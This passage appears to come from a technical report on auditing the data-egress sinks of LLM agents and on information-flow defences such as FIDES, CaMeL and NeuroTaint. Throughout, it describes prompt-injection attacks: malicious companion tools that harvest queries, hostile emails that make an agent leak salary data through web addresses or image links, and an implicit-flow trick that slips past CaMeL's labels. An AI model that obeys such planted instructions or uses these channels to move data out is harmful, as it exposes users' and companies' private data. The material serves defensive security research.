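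TaintP2X found 27 of 35 previously reported vulnerabilities, a recall of 77%. Most of the 35 involved running code or commands. Only two involved web requests, and TaintP2X found one of them.

It reported 101 paths in 4,772 popular GitHub projects. Nine led to web requests and two to email, while 74 led to running code or commands, which also matters for egress. All nine web requests went through `requests.get`, so an auditor who borrowed the sink list would want to check that it covers the other libraries Python programs use for web requests.

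TaintP2X also has a language model discard paths that look harmless. This reduced false alarms from 168 to 36, but it also reduced true findings from 95 to 78. Filtering may suit a team with little time to fix vulnerabilities, but an egress auditor would do better to keep the unfiltered list.

*Data Leakage Prevention in Agentic Applications via Preemptive Hardening* (Shukla, Bellov and colleagues, July 2026) describes a pipeline that is closer to an egress audit. It is meant to find and repair leaks before a company deploys an agent. The pipeline parses the code to find the agents and the tools each one can call. It marks a tool as an exfiltration sink if the tool's code makes outbound requests or forwards content to a remote service. It also rates each parameter by how much it can express, treating free text, file paths, web addresses and executable commands separately. In the office assistant,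 the body of an email would rate high and the time of an event low.

A language model then lists the paths from sensitive sources to these sinks, including paths through the agent's memory and through messages between agents. The pipeline ranks the paths and patches the worst ones, for example by restricting the values a parameter accepts.

Shukla and colleagues tested the patches by attacking five real applications and a standard set of agent tasks. The patches stopped every leak under basic attacks and 91% of leaks under harder ones. These figures measure how much the patches reduced leaks, not what share of the sinks was found.

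### Running the tools with marked inputs

Running a tool can reveal destinations that are hard to find in its code. The auditor puts the tool in an isolated environment whose only route out passes through a recording proxy and a name server the auditor controls. The auditor gives each parameter a unique marker, such as one random word in an event's title and another in its notes, then calls the tool without going through the model and searches the recorded traffic for the markers in plain and encoded forms.

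For tools that deliver data to people, the auditor also needs recipient accounts to monitor. With `create_event`, the auditor can invite an outside email account they own. If the event's title and notes arrive in that inbox, those fields are sinks, even though the tool contacted only the company's calendar server. For `run_python`, the auditor writes short programs that try to reach an outside server in several ways, including host-name lookups.

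A recording also picks up telemetry that a library sends, even if the tool's own code never mentions it. But it covers only what the tool did during the test. A tool may contact another server only when a request fails, or upload its usage reports once a day, so the auditor should trigger errors, try unusual arguments, and keep recording for some time afterwards. A marker can also disappear if a service summarises the text before passing it on.

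When testing an agent by running it, setup is often the hardest part. He et al. compared TaintP2X with AgentFuzz, which runs agents and searches for prompts that trigger dangerous calls. AgentFuzz found only 7 of the 35 known vulnerabilities, but it could not analyse 23 of them, partly because it could not build a working test environment. It found 7 of the other 12.

Testing each tool alone also misses how tools can affect one another. *Les Dissonances* (Li, Cui and colleagues, presented in February 2026) describes Chord, a system that tests for these effects. For each target tool, Chord writes a malicious companion tool with a description that makes it seem useful to the target. It then puts both in an agent's tool suite and gives the agent an ordinary task.

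One target was a YouTube search tool that needs its input as a comma-separated list. The companion's stated purpose was to prepare that list. When an agent was asked to find videos, it called the companion first and passed it the query, which the companion sent to the attacker's server. Companions for other tools collected names, home addresses and medical searches.

Chord tested 66 real tools from two popular agent frameworks. In at least 75% of cases, the agent called the malicious companion tool before, after or instead of the target. In 72% of those cases, or about 54% of all the tools tested, the companion could also collect data. These figures measure how easily an added tool can draw data from existing ones, not how many malicious tools exist. Adding a tool therefore adds more than its intended traffic, because its parameters can receive data from anywhere in the suite, including data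 that no legitimate use of the tool would need.

### Inspecting the host application

A complete review of the seven tools would still miss the chat window. To test it, an auditor can replace the model with a script that returns prepared replies. One reply contains an image, another a link, and another HTML, each with a different address on the auditor's server. The auditor opens the replies everywhere the host displays them, including phone apps, preview panes, notifications and exported documents, and records which addresses receive a request. The name server may also record lookups for links that nobody clicked.

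A script tests what the window would load if the model wrote a suspicious reply, so the result doesn't depend on whether the model agrees to write one. A pass in the main window does not cover the other displays, as Copilot's preview pane showed.

The host also keeps and forwards text out of the user's view. The auditor can put a marker in a conversation and look for it in log files, crash reports, saved memories and traffic to monitoring services. If the chat runs in a browser, the page may include trackers from advertising or analytics companies, which can receive the conversation's web address or title even when they get nothing else.

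Customers of a commercial host can record what their own browsers request, but not what happens on the vendor's servers, where ShadowLeak's requests came from. They can test for such server-side requests by asking the agent to open an address on a server they control and checking what arrives. This works for sinks they already suspect.

### Tools on other companies' servers

Many MCP tools run on someone else's server, so the auditor cannot read the deployed code or record the server's outgoing traffic. Kraishan obtained code for only two thirds of the 21,643 servers in the official registry. Even when a server's code is public, the operator may be running a different version.

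The first recipient of every argument to a remote tool is the company that operates the tool. If that company is outside the trusted boundary, every parameter that can carry private data is a sink, regardless of what the tool's code does with the data afterward.

The harder case is an operator inside the boundary that passes data on. PromptArmor's *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI* examined all 487 connectors (packaged links to outside services) then in Claude's directory. In 189 of them, at least one tool appeared highly likely to use a second AI service. Zoom's connector, for instance, has a tool for searching meetings. If a query contains sensitive text, Zoom may pass that text to any of twelve companies that process data for its AI features. These are judgements about what the tools probably do, since PromptArmor did not observe the traffic, but an auditor can use them to decide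 what to ask the vendor.

An auditor can also plant a unique web address in a document or query and watch for requests to it. A request from an unfamiliar company would show that the text had gone beyond the known recipients. If no request comes, the auditor learns little, because a recipient can store text without opening the links in it.

*ProbeID* (2026) proposes another way to check remote tools, by saving a set of test calls and repeating them later to see whether the answers change. Over 77 days, seven tools changed their behaviour but kept the same names. One AWS recommendation tool's answers drifted gradually from the saved ones, and the measured difference reached its maximum after 55 days. Some changes are harmless, such as those in a tool that reports current conditions. Because the method compares only answers, it would not detect a server that began copying every query to an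 advertiser while returning the same results.

### How quickly a list goes out of date

A July 2026 report suggested that audits of connectors go out of date very quickly. According to the headline of Antipov's *Думаете, что знаете, какие права выдали своему ИИ-агенту?* (2026), a Russian news story, a third of Claude and ChatGPT connectors had changed their permissions within six weeks. The figures came from PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes*, which tracked 2,517 connectors from mid-May to the end of June.

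The study found that 931 connectors, or 37%, changed, but this counts changes of any kind, including rewritten descriptions. PromptArmor counted 86 newly requested scopes, the specific permissions a connector asks for. If each had gone to a different connector, 3.4% of connectors would have requested a new scope, but Slack's connector alone went from one scope to 34. Antipov's article correctly gives 37% as the share of connectors that changed.

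Permission changes are also a poor guide to changes in egress. The connectors gained 1,686 tools, 664 existing tools changed the inputs they accept, and 50 connectors changed the address they communicate with. Any of these changes can add a sink or change its recipient. Only 21 connectors went from read-only to having tools that write, so a company that re-audited only after that kind of change would have missed almost all of the other changes.

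Aleph's connector began instructing the model to call a new tool, `submit_mcp_feedback`, whenever a tool returned a wrong or incomplete result. PromptArmor points out that this feedback could contain the sensitive data the user was working with. An auditor who had approved the connector before this change would have had no reason to look for the new sink.

"Every nine minutes" is an average over the whole collection. It works out to roughly 6,700 changes in six weeks, or about seven for each connector that changed, while 63% of connectors did not change. PromptArmor sells connector monitoring, so it benefits from an alarming figure, but the detailed counts are less alarming than the title.

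Studies of the official MCP registry give different rates for how often servers change because they measure different things. Kraishan found that, of the 8,900 servers that had published more than one version, 51% had changed the description, software packages or address they advertised, which is 21% of the whole registry. Among the 8,900, Kraishan also found 370 that kept their name but moved to a different host. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but someone who had already installed the server would get no notice and would be sending data to a host that nobody had reviewed.

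*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) tracked all servers in the registry for 89 days. About 12% of entries changed within 30 days, and three quarters of the entries observed long enough never changed. The most active 5% of servers produced 61% of the changes.

Bharti found that re-auditing the 5% of servers that had changed most often would catch only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions changed next, because most of those had no history of such changes. It would also miss all new servers. Bharti recommends storing a hash (a short fingerprint) of each description, re-checking a server as soon as its hash changes, and reviewing the whole catalogue from time to time.

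An egress audit should fingerprint more than the registry entry. The registry does not record tool definitions, so the auditor has to request the tool list from each server and fingerprint every name, description, schema and annotation, along with the server's address. Some of PromptArmor's changes would appear in this list but not in the registry. A server can still change its code without changing any of that text, so the auditor needs to repeat the tests with marked inputs even when no fingerprint has changed.

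### The office assistant's sinks

The four methods together give the office assistant six immediate sinks, through which data can leave during or soon after a task.

| Sink | What carries the data | Who can receive it | How to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `send_email` | Recipient, subject, body | Anyone with an email address | Description |
| `fetch_url` | Address | The operator of the site, and of the name server for its domain | Source code, or a run with a marked address |
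| `web_search` | Query | The search company | Source code, or a run with a marked query |
| `create_event` | Attendees, title, time, notes | Guests outside the company, and their email providers | A run that invites an outside account |
| `run_python` | Code | Any server the program can reach | Test programs run inside the sandbox |
| Chat window | Image addresses and links in the reply | Any server that an address names | Prepared replies shown in the host |

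The first audit reported only `send_email`, so it found one of these six, a recall of at most 17%.

Some sinks are more useful to an attacker than others. An attacker can choose the recipient in `send_email` and the site in `fetch_url`, and `run_python` could send out whole files if its sandbox has network access. A search query goes to a search company, where the attacker probably can't read it. The query is still on the list because the company is outside the boundary, and an employee's confidential plans can leak to it without any attacker. The event's time can carry only a little data, but a series of events could carry more.

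`read_email` and `search_files` are not on the list because their arguments go only to the company's own servers. The auditor should confirm this with a recording, particularly for `read_email`, because opening a message may also load its images, which would let the sender learn that somebody opened it. An attacker who had sent many messages, each with its own image, could then learn a few bits from which ones the agent chose to open, much as Paul did with links.

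Three other places hold or receive the assistant's data, and whether they are sinks depends on where the boundary is. Logs, the simplest case, stay inside the boundary if the host writes them to the company's own server. They are a sink if the host sends them to an outside monitoring service, and because they may contain every query, address and email body, they could expose more data than most of the tools.

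Stored memory is text that the host saves from one conversation and adds to the context of later ones. Memory kept on the company's own machines is not itself an egress sink, but it can carry a salary figure from Monday's task into Thursday's, where the model may put it in a search query. An auditor who tested each conversation separately would miss this path, so the list should include memory as storage and note who can read it and which sessions load it. If another company outside the boundary hosts the memory, writing to it is egress.

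The model provider receives the entire context at every step, including emails and files that the assistant never sends anywhere else. The example places the provider inside the boundary, so this is not a leak. A hospital or bank that drew the boundary around its own machines would have to count the provider as the largest sink, and could close it only by running the model on those machines or by withholding the data from the agent.

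## What breaks when data passes through a language model?

The office assistant has two sources of private data, `read_email` and `search_files`, and six immediate sinks. An ordinary taint analysis would trace the data from each source to each sink. But the data passes through the language model on the way, and no code describes what the model does with it.

### The missing rule

Taint analysis tracks data through a function by following its code or by applying a short hand-written rule about what it does, and neither method works for a language model. Suppose the assistant reads a customer's email and sends a reply. No line of code passes the result of `read_email` to `send_email`, because the model writes the second call itself. Anything in the context can affect anything the model writes, so a useful rule would have to state which parts of the context end up in which argument, and that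 changes with every request.

*Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how existing analysers handle the boundary between natural language (NL) and programming language (PL). CodeQL and Semgrep, two widely used analysers, treat a model's output as unrelated to its input, so they miss every data flow that passes through the model.

A model's attention weights are useful evidence of whether data flowed through it, but they can't prove that data did not flow. Most language models are transformers, which move information from one position in a text to another through attention, in which each position gives a weight to every earlier one. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sightline* that if no later position attends to a passage, small changes to that passage cannot affect the output. In practice, nearly every passage gets some attention, and even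 a tiny weight doesn't rule out a flow. *Sightline* constructs a case in which a passage gets a weight of about two billionths, yet changing it reverses the output because the new text attracts nearly all the attention. Nothing so extreme occurred in the paper's tests on real calls.

### Twelve pairs, all flagged

The safe rule is to assume the worst, as FlowDroid does for unfamiliar native methods. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) applies the same idea to agents. The model's output gets the labels of all the messages and tool descriptions in its context:

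$$\tau(\text{output}) = \tau(m_1) \cup \tau(m_2) \cup \dots \cup \tau(m_n)$$

Here $m_1$ to $m_n$ are the messages and descriptions, and $\tau$ gives the set of labels on each, as in TaintDroid. If the output is a tool call, the labels cover the choice of tool and every argument. The paper calls this rule "sound but may be overly conservative". It catches every flow from the context into a call, but also reports flows that never happened.

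In the office assistant, data from either private source can reach any of the six sinks through the model, so the rule flags all 2 × 6 = 12 source-sink pairs, even though each has an ordinary use.

| Sink | Data from an email | Data from a file |
|---|---|---|
| `send_email` | Answer a customer's question | Send a supplier an order |
| `fetch_url` | Open a link from a client | Open a reference cited in a report |
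| `web_search` | Look up a company that wrote in | Check a price from a plan |
| `create_event` | Book a meeting that a client proposed | Invite people from a guest list |
| `run_python` | Add up the invoices in a thread | Chart the sales in a spreadsheet |
| Chat window | Summarise unread messages | Answer a question about a contract |

An auditor therefore can't shorten the list by dropping pairs that nobody needs. In the salary theft described earlier, the assistant puts figures from a file into a web address. Opening a reference cited in a report uses the same pair.

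When the assistant answers a customer, it sends out private data, as the user wants. Tracing the data can't settle whether such a flow is allowed, because that depends on what the user and the company permit. But if the user asks for Friday's weather after the assistant has read a contract, the rule gives the search query the contract's label and causes a false alarm, since the query contains nothing from the contract.

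Such errors accumulate during a session. In the ten-line example, storing "finished" in `note` removed the variable's taint, but new text in a context does not overwrite the old. Once the assistant has read an email, every later call carries that email's label. Even if the host deletes the email to save space, the notes the model wrote after reading it keep the label.

Xu and colleagues tested the taint-everything rule on 62 Python files that call a model and contain a dangerous sink, such as a database command. They paired each value that the program inserts into a prompt with each sink, which gave 353 pairs. For each pair, reviewers judged whether an attacker who controlled the value could affect what reached the sink. The rule found all 110 real flows but also raised 243 false alarms, a precision of 31%.

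The model probably caused only a minority of these false alarms, since only 7% of the 8,119 inserted values in the researchers' full collection left no trace in its output. Most presumably arose because the program's ordinary code did not carry the output to that sink. *Sightline* found a somewhat higher share of unused values, 12% to 14%, in a newer collection. In both collections, programmers had chosen each input for a purpose, but an agent's context also holds whatever the agent happened to read earlier, so the rule probably makes more errors with agents.

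### Matching copied text

A looser rule raises an alarm only if a tool call contains text copied from a labelled source. ZeptoClaw, a personal AI assistant with public source code, takes this approach, which its documentation calls "pragmatic substring matching".

When a tool returns text from the web, ZeptoClaw 0.9.1 labels it as untrusted and stores the first 200 bytes (about 200 English characters). Before running a shell command, it searches the command for all of the stored text. This works if the web text is a short malicious command and the model copies it exactly. But if the model copies a command from the middle of a long page, the copy won't match because it doesn't contain the page's first 200 bytes. ZeptoClaw also converts the command to JSON before searching it. JSON writes line breaks and double quotation marks as backslash codes, so stored text that contains either won't match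 even an exact copy.

The only private data this check looks for is credentials. It scans each tool's output for nine prefixes, such as the `sk-` that begins OpenAI and Anthropic keys, and stores each match with up to 20 of the characters that follow. It then blocks that text from four tools, which run shell commands, fetch pages, make web requests and send messages, but not from any others. A salary review contains no such prefix, so the file reader's output gets no label, and the model could copy the whole review into a web address without triggering this check.

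Better matching of copied text would still miss much of what models do. Xu and colleagues distinguish five levels at which an input can survive in the output, with these examples:

| What survives | Input and output | Would text matching find it? |
|---|---|---|
| The words | "GDP of France" becomes "The GDP of France is $2.78T" | Yes |
| The meaning | "fix the login bug" becomes "Resolve the authentication issue" | No |
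| The main points | A 500-word document becomes two sentences | Only if a phrase survives |
| A single signal | A product review becomes the score 4 | No |
| Nothing | A system prompt leaves no trace | There is nothing to find |

The model copied whole phrases in 33% of the 8,119 values, paraphrased in 14%, reduced the input to a category in 10% and translated it in 3%. These shares overlap because one output can fall into several of these groups, and one copied phrase is enough for a matcher to raise an alarm.

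*Sightline* tested a matcher that looks for the longest piece of text shared by input and output. Scores were the average of two F1 scores, one for inputs that reached the output and one for inputs that did not. The matcher scored roughly 70, compared with about 47 for tainting everything and 83 to 85 for an attention-based method. Text matching therefore sorts ordinary inputs much better than tainting everything does. But tainting everything never misses a flow, while an attacker can defeat text matching by asking the model to translate the data first.

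Output that resembles a source also doesn't prove that data flowed from it. If a model writes France's GDP, the figure may have come from a confidential file or from training. Cai and colleagues built a detector that compares meanings as well as words, and most of its false alarms involved text on the same topic as the source or facts the model could have produced without it.

### Three classes of flow

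Cai and colleagues divide flows through an agent into three classes, each of which resembles a familiar problem in Android apps.

In explicit content propagation, content from the source appears in the sink's arguments, possibly in different words. In one test case, a web page contains a patient's confidential note and a hidden instruction to rewrite the note in polished language and include it in a research memo. The agent's memo gives the patient's diagnosis and treatment but doesn't copy any passage from the page word for word.

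Android apps also transform text, by joining, cutting and encoding strings, but an analyser has rules that carry the taint through these operations, whatever the resulting text looks like. When data passes through a model, the analyst has to recognise it by its content, which gets harder with each rewording. Cai and colleagues' detector missed 13 flows, and in ten of them the data had become harder to recognise through repeated paraphrasing or storage in memory.

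In implicit control influence, the source affects which tool the agent calls, or whether it calls one, although none of the source's content appears in the arguments. For example, an untrusted email presented as a company policy makes an agent forward later messages to an attacker, and those messages contain none of the policy's text. But if the model took the attacker's address from the email, the recipient field contains part of the source, so one attack can involve both classes.

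Cai and colleagues define this influence by comparing two runs. Let $\Pi$ be the actual run, in which step $i$ returned the suspect text and step $j$ called a sink. Let $\Pi'$ be the same run with that text replaced by something neutral, such as "No relevant information found". The text influenced the sink call if

$$tool_j \notin \Pi' \quad \text{or} \quad args_j^{\Pi'} \neq args_j^{\Pi}.$$

In words, without the text, the agent would not have called that tool or would have given it different arguments.

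The Android counterpart is the implicit flow, as in the earlier merger example. In an Android app, the developer wrote the condition, so an analyst can find it in the code. With an agent, an outside attacker can add a condition in a sentence or two of plain English. For example, an email could tell the assistant to search the private files for a merger, then open one page if it finds a match and a different page if it doesn't.

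*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent can leak private facts through actions it declines to take, and a label can't mark a call that the agent never made.

In asynchronous provenance reuse, the source and the sink belong to different sessions, or the data passes through persistent memory between them. In one test case, each session looks ordinary by itself. In the first, an agent saves a confidential forecast that a project will earn $84.6 million. Three days later, a user asks for an operations report, and the agent retrieves the forecast and includes the figure.

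An Android app can do the same with a file. Cai and colleagues store labels with each memory entry, much as TaintDroid did with files. But an app's code usually names the file it opens, while an agent's memory may return whatever resembles the current request. The auditor therefore can't tell from the code which later sessions will load the forecast. Under the safe rule, every call in those sessions would carry the forecast's label.

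### Different runs of the same task

The counterfactual definition works best if an agent does the same thing whenever it gets the same input. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested this with six models and 19 tasks. Each model attempted each task ten times, using simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same call. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity between runs averaged 0.87 for the sequence of tools and 0.69 for their arguments. Ten runs of a task produced 1.6 to 3.3 different tool sequences on average, depending on the model.

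Those models, which include GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, are now old. But *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026) also describes agents that start from identical states and call different tools. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that such variation complicates compliance audits. Yagubyan found that differences in arguments had little effect on whether the agent completed its task, since a search often works equally well with different wording. Those differences matter more in an egress audit, because the arguments carry the data out.

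The auditor can't remove this variation by making the model always choose the most probable next token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that models accessed over the internet still give varying answers. The main reason, which Willison (2025) quotes, is that the number of requests the server processes together varies with its load, which a customer can't control.

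A difference between two runs is therefore weak evidence of influence. The auditor has to compare how often the agent makes a particular call with the suspect text and without it. Suppose removing an email lowers the chance of the call from 90% to 80%. The auditor would need about 200 runs with the email and 200 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the usual 5% significance level, and those runs would test only one email and one sink.

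Removing text can give the wrong answer even when the agent behaves consistently. If the same salary figure appears in an email and a file, removing either one leaves the other for the agent to use, so the test wrongly rules out both as the source. *Sightline* measured this by adding two extra copies of a value to each prompt and then removing only the original. The removal test's scores fell from 93–97 to 54–69, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

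Variation also affects simpler tests that only look for leaks. Lin and colleagues tried each chain of tool calls with five different prompts. At least one prompt caused over-exposure in 57% of the chains, but only 38% of all the prompts did. With one prompt per chain, they would have found only about two thirds of the affected chains.

### Any order and any content

Android calls an app's methods only in certain orders, but a model can call its tools in any order. With seven tools, there are $7^5 = 16{,}807$ possible sequences of five calls.

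Lin and colleagues reduce this number by building a graph of the sequences that make sense. They link two tools if one returns a type of data that the other accepts. Types alone rule out few links when many tools accept and return text, so a language model removes links that seem illogical. This left 608 chains from a source of private data to a sink, across four test agents with 121 functions in total. The graph missed 20 of the 321 links it should have contained.

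This pruning suits the accidental leaks that Lin and colleagues study, but an attacker can ask for a sequence of tool calls that no sensible user would want. Lin and colleagues give the link from reading an email to reading a file as an example of an illogical one, yet the salary theft depended on much the same link.

Many of an agent's tool parameters accept free text, so their type doesn't show which source their data will come from. The query in `web_search` could be a few search terms, a paragraph from a contract or an encoded list of card numbers. A 100-character query that uses a 64-character alphabet can carry 600 bits, enough for eleven 16-digit card numbers.

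### What still works

The list of sinks doesn't depend on what the model does. The address in `fetch_url` can carry data out on every run, whatever the model writes there, so finding the six sinks is still useful.

Taint analysis also still works inside each tool, where the data passes through ordinary code, though it misses some flows, as it did when measured on Android. It can show that a tool ignores one of its parameters, or trace private data from where a tool reads it to the result the tool returns.

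The host knows which tool produced each result, so it can label the result before the model sees it. Lin and colleagues label individual fields of a record, such as a card's security code, and then look for them in the data that reaches the sink. This search is easier in a test, where the auditor has planted the values and knows what to look for.

Labels on results can also show that a call is safe. If the assistant has only searched the web, has loaded no stored memory, and has received nothing private from the user, its context contains no private data. The auditor can clear every call up to that point without examining the arguments. Once the assistant opens its first email, the auditor can no longer clear later calls this way.

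## Can taint be tracked through the model, or kept out of it?

Nobody can write a reliable rule for what a language model does with its input, so researchers have looked for ways to do without one. Some keep labelled data away from the model that chooses the tool calls, so that ordinary code can carry the labels. Others let the agent run normally and work out afterwards which source affected which call. Both approaches score well on benchmarks, but they need someone else to supply the list of sinks.

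### Data the planner never reads

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* presents FIDES, a system from Microsoft researchers that labels every message and tool result. The label records whether the content is trusted or could have come from an attacker, and who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people who may read both pieces may read the result. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read a contract, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read an email, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

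Before each tool call, the host checks the labels against the owner's policy, which uses two rules. The trusted-action rule permits a call only if nothing untrusted could have influenced the choice to make it. The permitted-flow rule lets a call send data out only if every recipient is allowed to read that data.

The trusted-action rule alone would make an office assistant nearly useless, because its whole context becomes untrusted once it opens an email. FIDES therefore stores untrusted results in variables. The planning model, which chooses the tool calls, receives only a variable's name. It can pass that name to another tool, and the host fills in the content when it makes the call. If a task requires reading the text, for example to summarise it, a second, quarantined model does so. This model has no tools, and its answer goes into another variable. Willison proposed this division of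 work in 2023 as the dual-LLM pattern.

Suppose an employee asks the office assistant to summarise the last three emails and send the summary to Dana, a manager. One of the emails contains the instructions from the salary theft described earlier. Under FIDES, the request runs as follows:

1. The planning model calls `read_email` three times. The host stores the messages in variables, marks them as untrusted and shows the model only the variables' names.
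2. The planning model asks the quarantined model for a summary. The quarantined model reads the attacker's instructions, but it cannot call `search_files` or `fetch_url`.
3. The planning model calls `send_email` with Dana's address and the name of the variable that holds the summary. It has read nothing untrusted, so the call passes the trusted-action rule.

The theft fails because the model with the tools never reads the instructions. FIDES allows the planning model to open a variable, but doing so makes the context untrusted. The host would then block the request to the attacker's page if the owner had placed `fetch_url` under one of the rules.

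The attacker can still influence the summary. The quarantined model might follow an instruction to put the text of the other two emails into an image address, and the data could then leak when Dana opened the message, as it did with Copilot Cowork. The check on `send_email` would pass because Dana is the recipient the employee asked for.

Some tasks require the planning model to learn something from the data. For example, to book a meeting only if an email asks for one, the planning model can have the quarantined model answer yes or no and then read the answer. A yes-or-no answer leaves almost no room for an attacker's instructions, so the owner may decide to allow it. But the agent's next action reveals a little about the email. Neither FIDES nor TaintDroid is designed to stop such implicit flows.

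### A program written in advance

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates planning from data more strictly. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the planning model receives the user's request and turns it into a program in a restricted form of Python. For Dana's summary, a simplified program might be:

```python
1   emails = [read_email(1), read_email(2), read_email(3)]
2   summary = ask_quarantined_model("Summarise these", emails)
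3   send_email(DANA, "Recent emails", summary)
```

An interpreter written in ordinary code runs the program and attaches capabilities to each value, which record where the value came from and who may read it. The summary inherits the capabilities of all three emails, and before running line 3 the interpreter checks whether the policy allows Dana to receive the summary. This is the same kind of tracing as in the earlier ten-line example, with the quarantined model treated as another function. The attacker's email can change the text of the summary but cannot add a line to the program.

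The tradeoff is that the planning model must write the whole program before any result arrives. The program can branch on a result, but the model can't plan for "do whatever this email asks". *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to teams of agents, reports that tool descriptions also had to specify the format of every result, because the planner writes the code that parses results before it receives any. That is a modest, one-time job for each set of tools. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) adds that the program can't define its own functions, and warns that a value loses its labels if it enters a model's conversation, for instance when the program prints it.

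Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found a gap in the tracking itself. CaMeL does handle the simple case in which a program tests a secret and sends an email if the test succeeds. It fails when the secret passes through a branch that the program doesn't take. Adapted to the earlier merger example, the trick looks like this:

```python
1   quiet = True
2   merger = True
3   if "merger" in document:
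4       quiet = False
5   if quiet:
6       merger = False
7   if merger:
8       send_email(OUTSIDER, "Yes", "")
```

If the document mentions a merger, line 4 runs and CaMeL taints `quiet`. The program then skips line 6, so nothing taints `merger`, which still holds the value true. Line 7 tests `merger`, which CaMeL treats as public, and the email goes out. Garby and colleagues also note that CaMeL's interpreter runs inside an ordinary loop that retries failed programs. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each retry can reveal another bit.

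An attacker who controls only an email would struggle to exploit this gap, because the planning model writes the program without reading the email. The gap matters more to anyone who relies on CaMeL's labels as proof that nothing leaked. Garby and colleagues therefore designed a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label, and used the proof checker Lean to prove that labelled data can't influence unlabelled results. The proof doesn't cover what an outsider can learn from whether the program finishes.

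### What the protection costs

Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 office, travel, banking and Slack tasks and 36 attacker goals. The FIDES evaluation used GPT-4o, now an old model.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Workspace tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 152 | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary, with label checks | 0 | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
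| FIDES, checks turned off | 21 | 64% | 50% | 65% | 64% |
| FIDES, with label checks | 0 | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

Label checks stopped every attack, even for an ordinary agent, and hiding data in variables recovered part of the lost usefulness. But in runs without attacks, FIDES completed only about half of the banking and Slack tasks. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids.

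Zero successful attacks means that none broke the researchers' policy. AgentDojo's own scoring counted three successes against FIDES with checks, all in Slack. The researchers excluded them, explaining that their policy allows some of the actions the benchmark counts as attacks, such as sending certain Slack messages without links. They also marked as untrusted exactly those fields that at least one of the benchmark's attacks used, an advantage no real owner has.

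Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that such tables make label checks look too expensive. Many products already ask the user to approve each action with consequences, so a fair comparison should count the approvals. They built Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planning model knows the labels and the policy, and has to justify opening a variable before it does so. With GPT-5, the results on AgentDojo were:

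| Agent | Tasks completed without approval | Tasks completed with approvals | Approvals needed in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35% | 72% | 52 |
| Ordinary, with label checks | 43% | 72% | 40 |
| FIDES | 57% | 79% | 41 |
| Prudentia | 73% | 80% | 7 |

On this measure, the labels save work because the user only has to decide cases the policy can't. With Prudentia, the user can also vouch for a document instead of approving each action based on it, so an email with ten tasks needs one decision instead of ten. The user's judgement then matters a great deal, because vouching for an email with invisible instructions would make those instructions trusted too.

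The planning also makes tasks more expensive. With GPT-4o, an average task cost 4 to 6 cents under Prudentia, compared with 0.4 to 1.1 cents for an ordinary agent with label checks. Kolluri and colleagues had not tried to reduce the cost.

CaMeL's policy checks also reduce its usefulness, halving the number of banking tasks it completed in tests by Garby and colleagues. An agent written in their own language, with checks always on, did about as well as CaMeL without checks, and attackers succeeded in two of 1,296 runs.

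### Exits the checks leave open

FIDES normally checks only tool calls and treats answers to the user as harmless, so it doesn't cover the chat window, although its designers note that a host could check answers too. In one run that Kolluri and colleagues describe, the agent opened an untrusted email and copied a password-reset link from it into its answer without approval. The user had asked for that link, but a hostile email would enter the planning model's context in the same way and could contain instructions to put private data into an image address. If the model followed them and the chat window loaded the image, the request would send the data out, as in EchoLeak.

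Accidental leaks can also get through. Kolluri and colleagues allow a sending tool to run if it satisfies either rule, so a call the model chose in a trusted context can send private data to people who aren't on the data's list of readers. That makes sense when the user wants to share something new, but it wouldn't have stopped the agent in the earlier example from sending the auditor a card number along with the payment date.

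The guarantees also do not cover malicious tools, such as the one that collected YouTube queries by offering to format them.

### Reconstructing the flow from the log

Cai and colleagues take the other approach with NeuroTaint, which examines the log after an agent has finished. It can't prevent a leak, but it doesn't restrict the agent either. Its sources are tools that return untrusted content, so an auditor who wanted to trace private data would have to add the tools that read it. For each sink call, NeuroTaint takes the earlier sources that could have reached it and applies up to five tests:

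1. It appends a random code to the text that a source returns. If the code turns up in the sink's arguments, the agent copied the text. The test fails if the model drops the code, or if NeuroTaint has no way to change the source's text.
2. It measures the longest sequence that the source and the arguments share in the same order, and raises an alarm if this is at least 15% of the shorter text.
3. It converts both texts into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar when two texts have similar meanings. This can catch a paraphrase.
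4. It splits the source into short passages and compares each one separately, because one planted sentence hardly changes the embedding of a long page.
5. If it has found nothing so far, it asks a language model whether the agent would have made the same call had the source returned something neutral.

In the salary theft, the attacker's web address appears in both the email and the call to `fetch_url`, so the overlap test would probably connect them. The last question is meant to catch implicit control influence, which leaves no text for the overlap test to match.

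In that last step, NeuroTaint predicts the counterfactual instead of running the agent again without the source. It gives a model both versions of the context and accepts the model's answer and self-reported confidence. Each question takes an average of 457 tokens, which is far less computation than the hundreds of runs a proper comparison can require, but the method relies on another model's prediction of the agent's behaviour instead of observing that behaviour.

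### How good is NeuroTaint?

Agent TaintBench has 200 scenarios with a flow and 200 without. NeuroTaint found 187 of the flows and raised 16 false alarms, for a precision of 0.921, a recall of 0.935 and an F1 score of 0.928. FIDES found 108 and raised 106 false alarms, for an F1 score of 0.522. The table groups the scenarios by the three classes of flow described earlier and by the kind of control.

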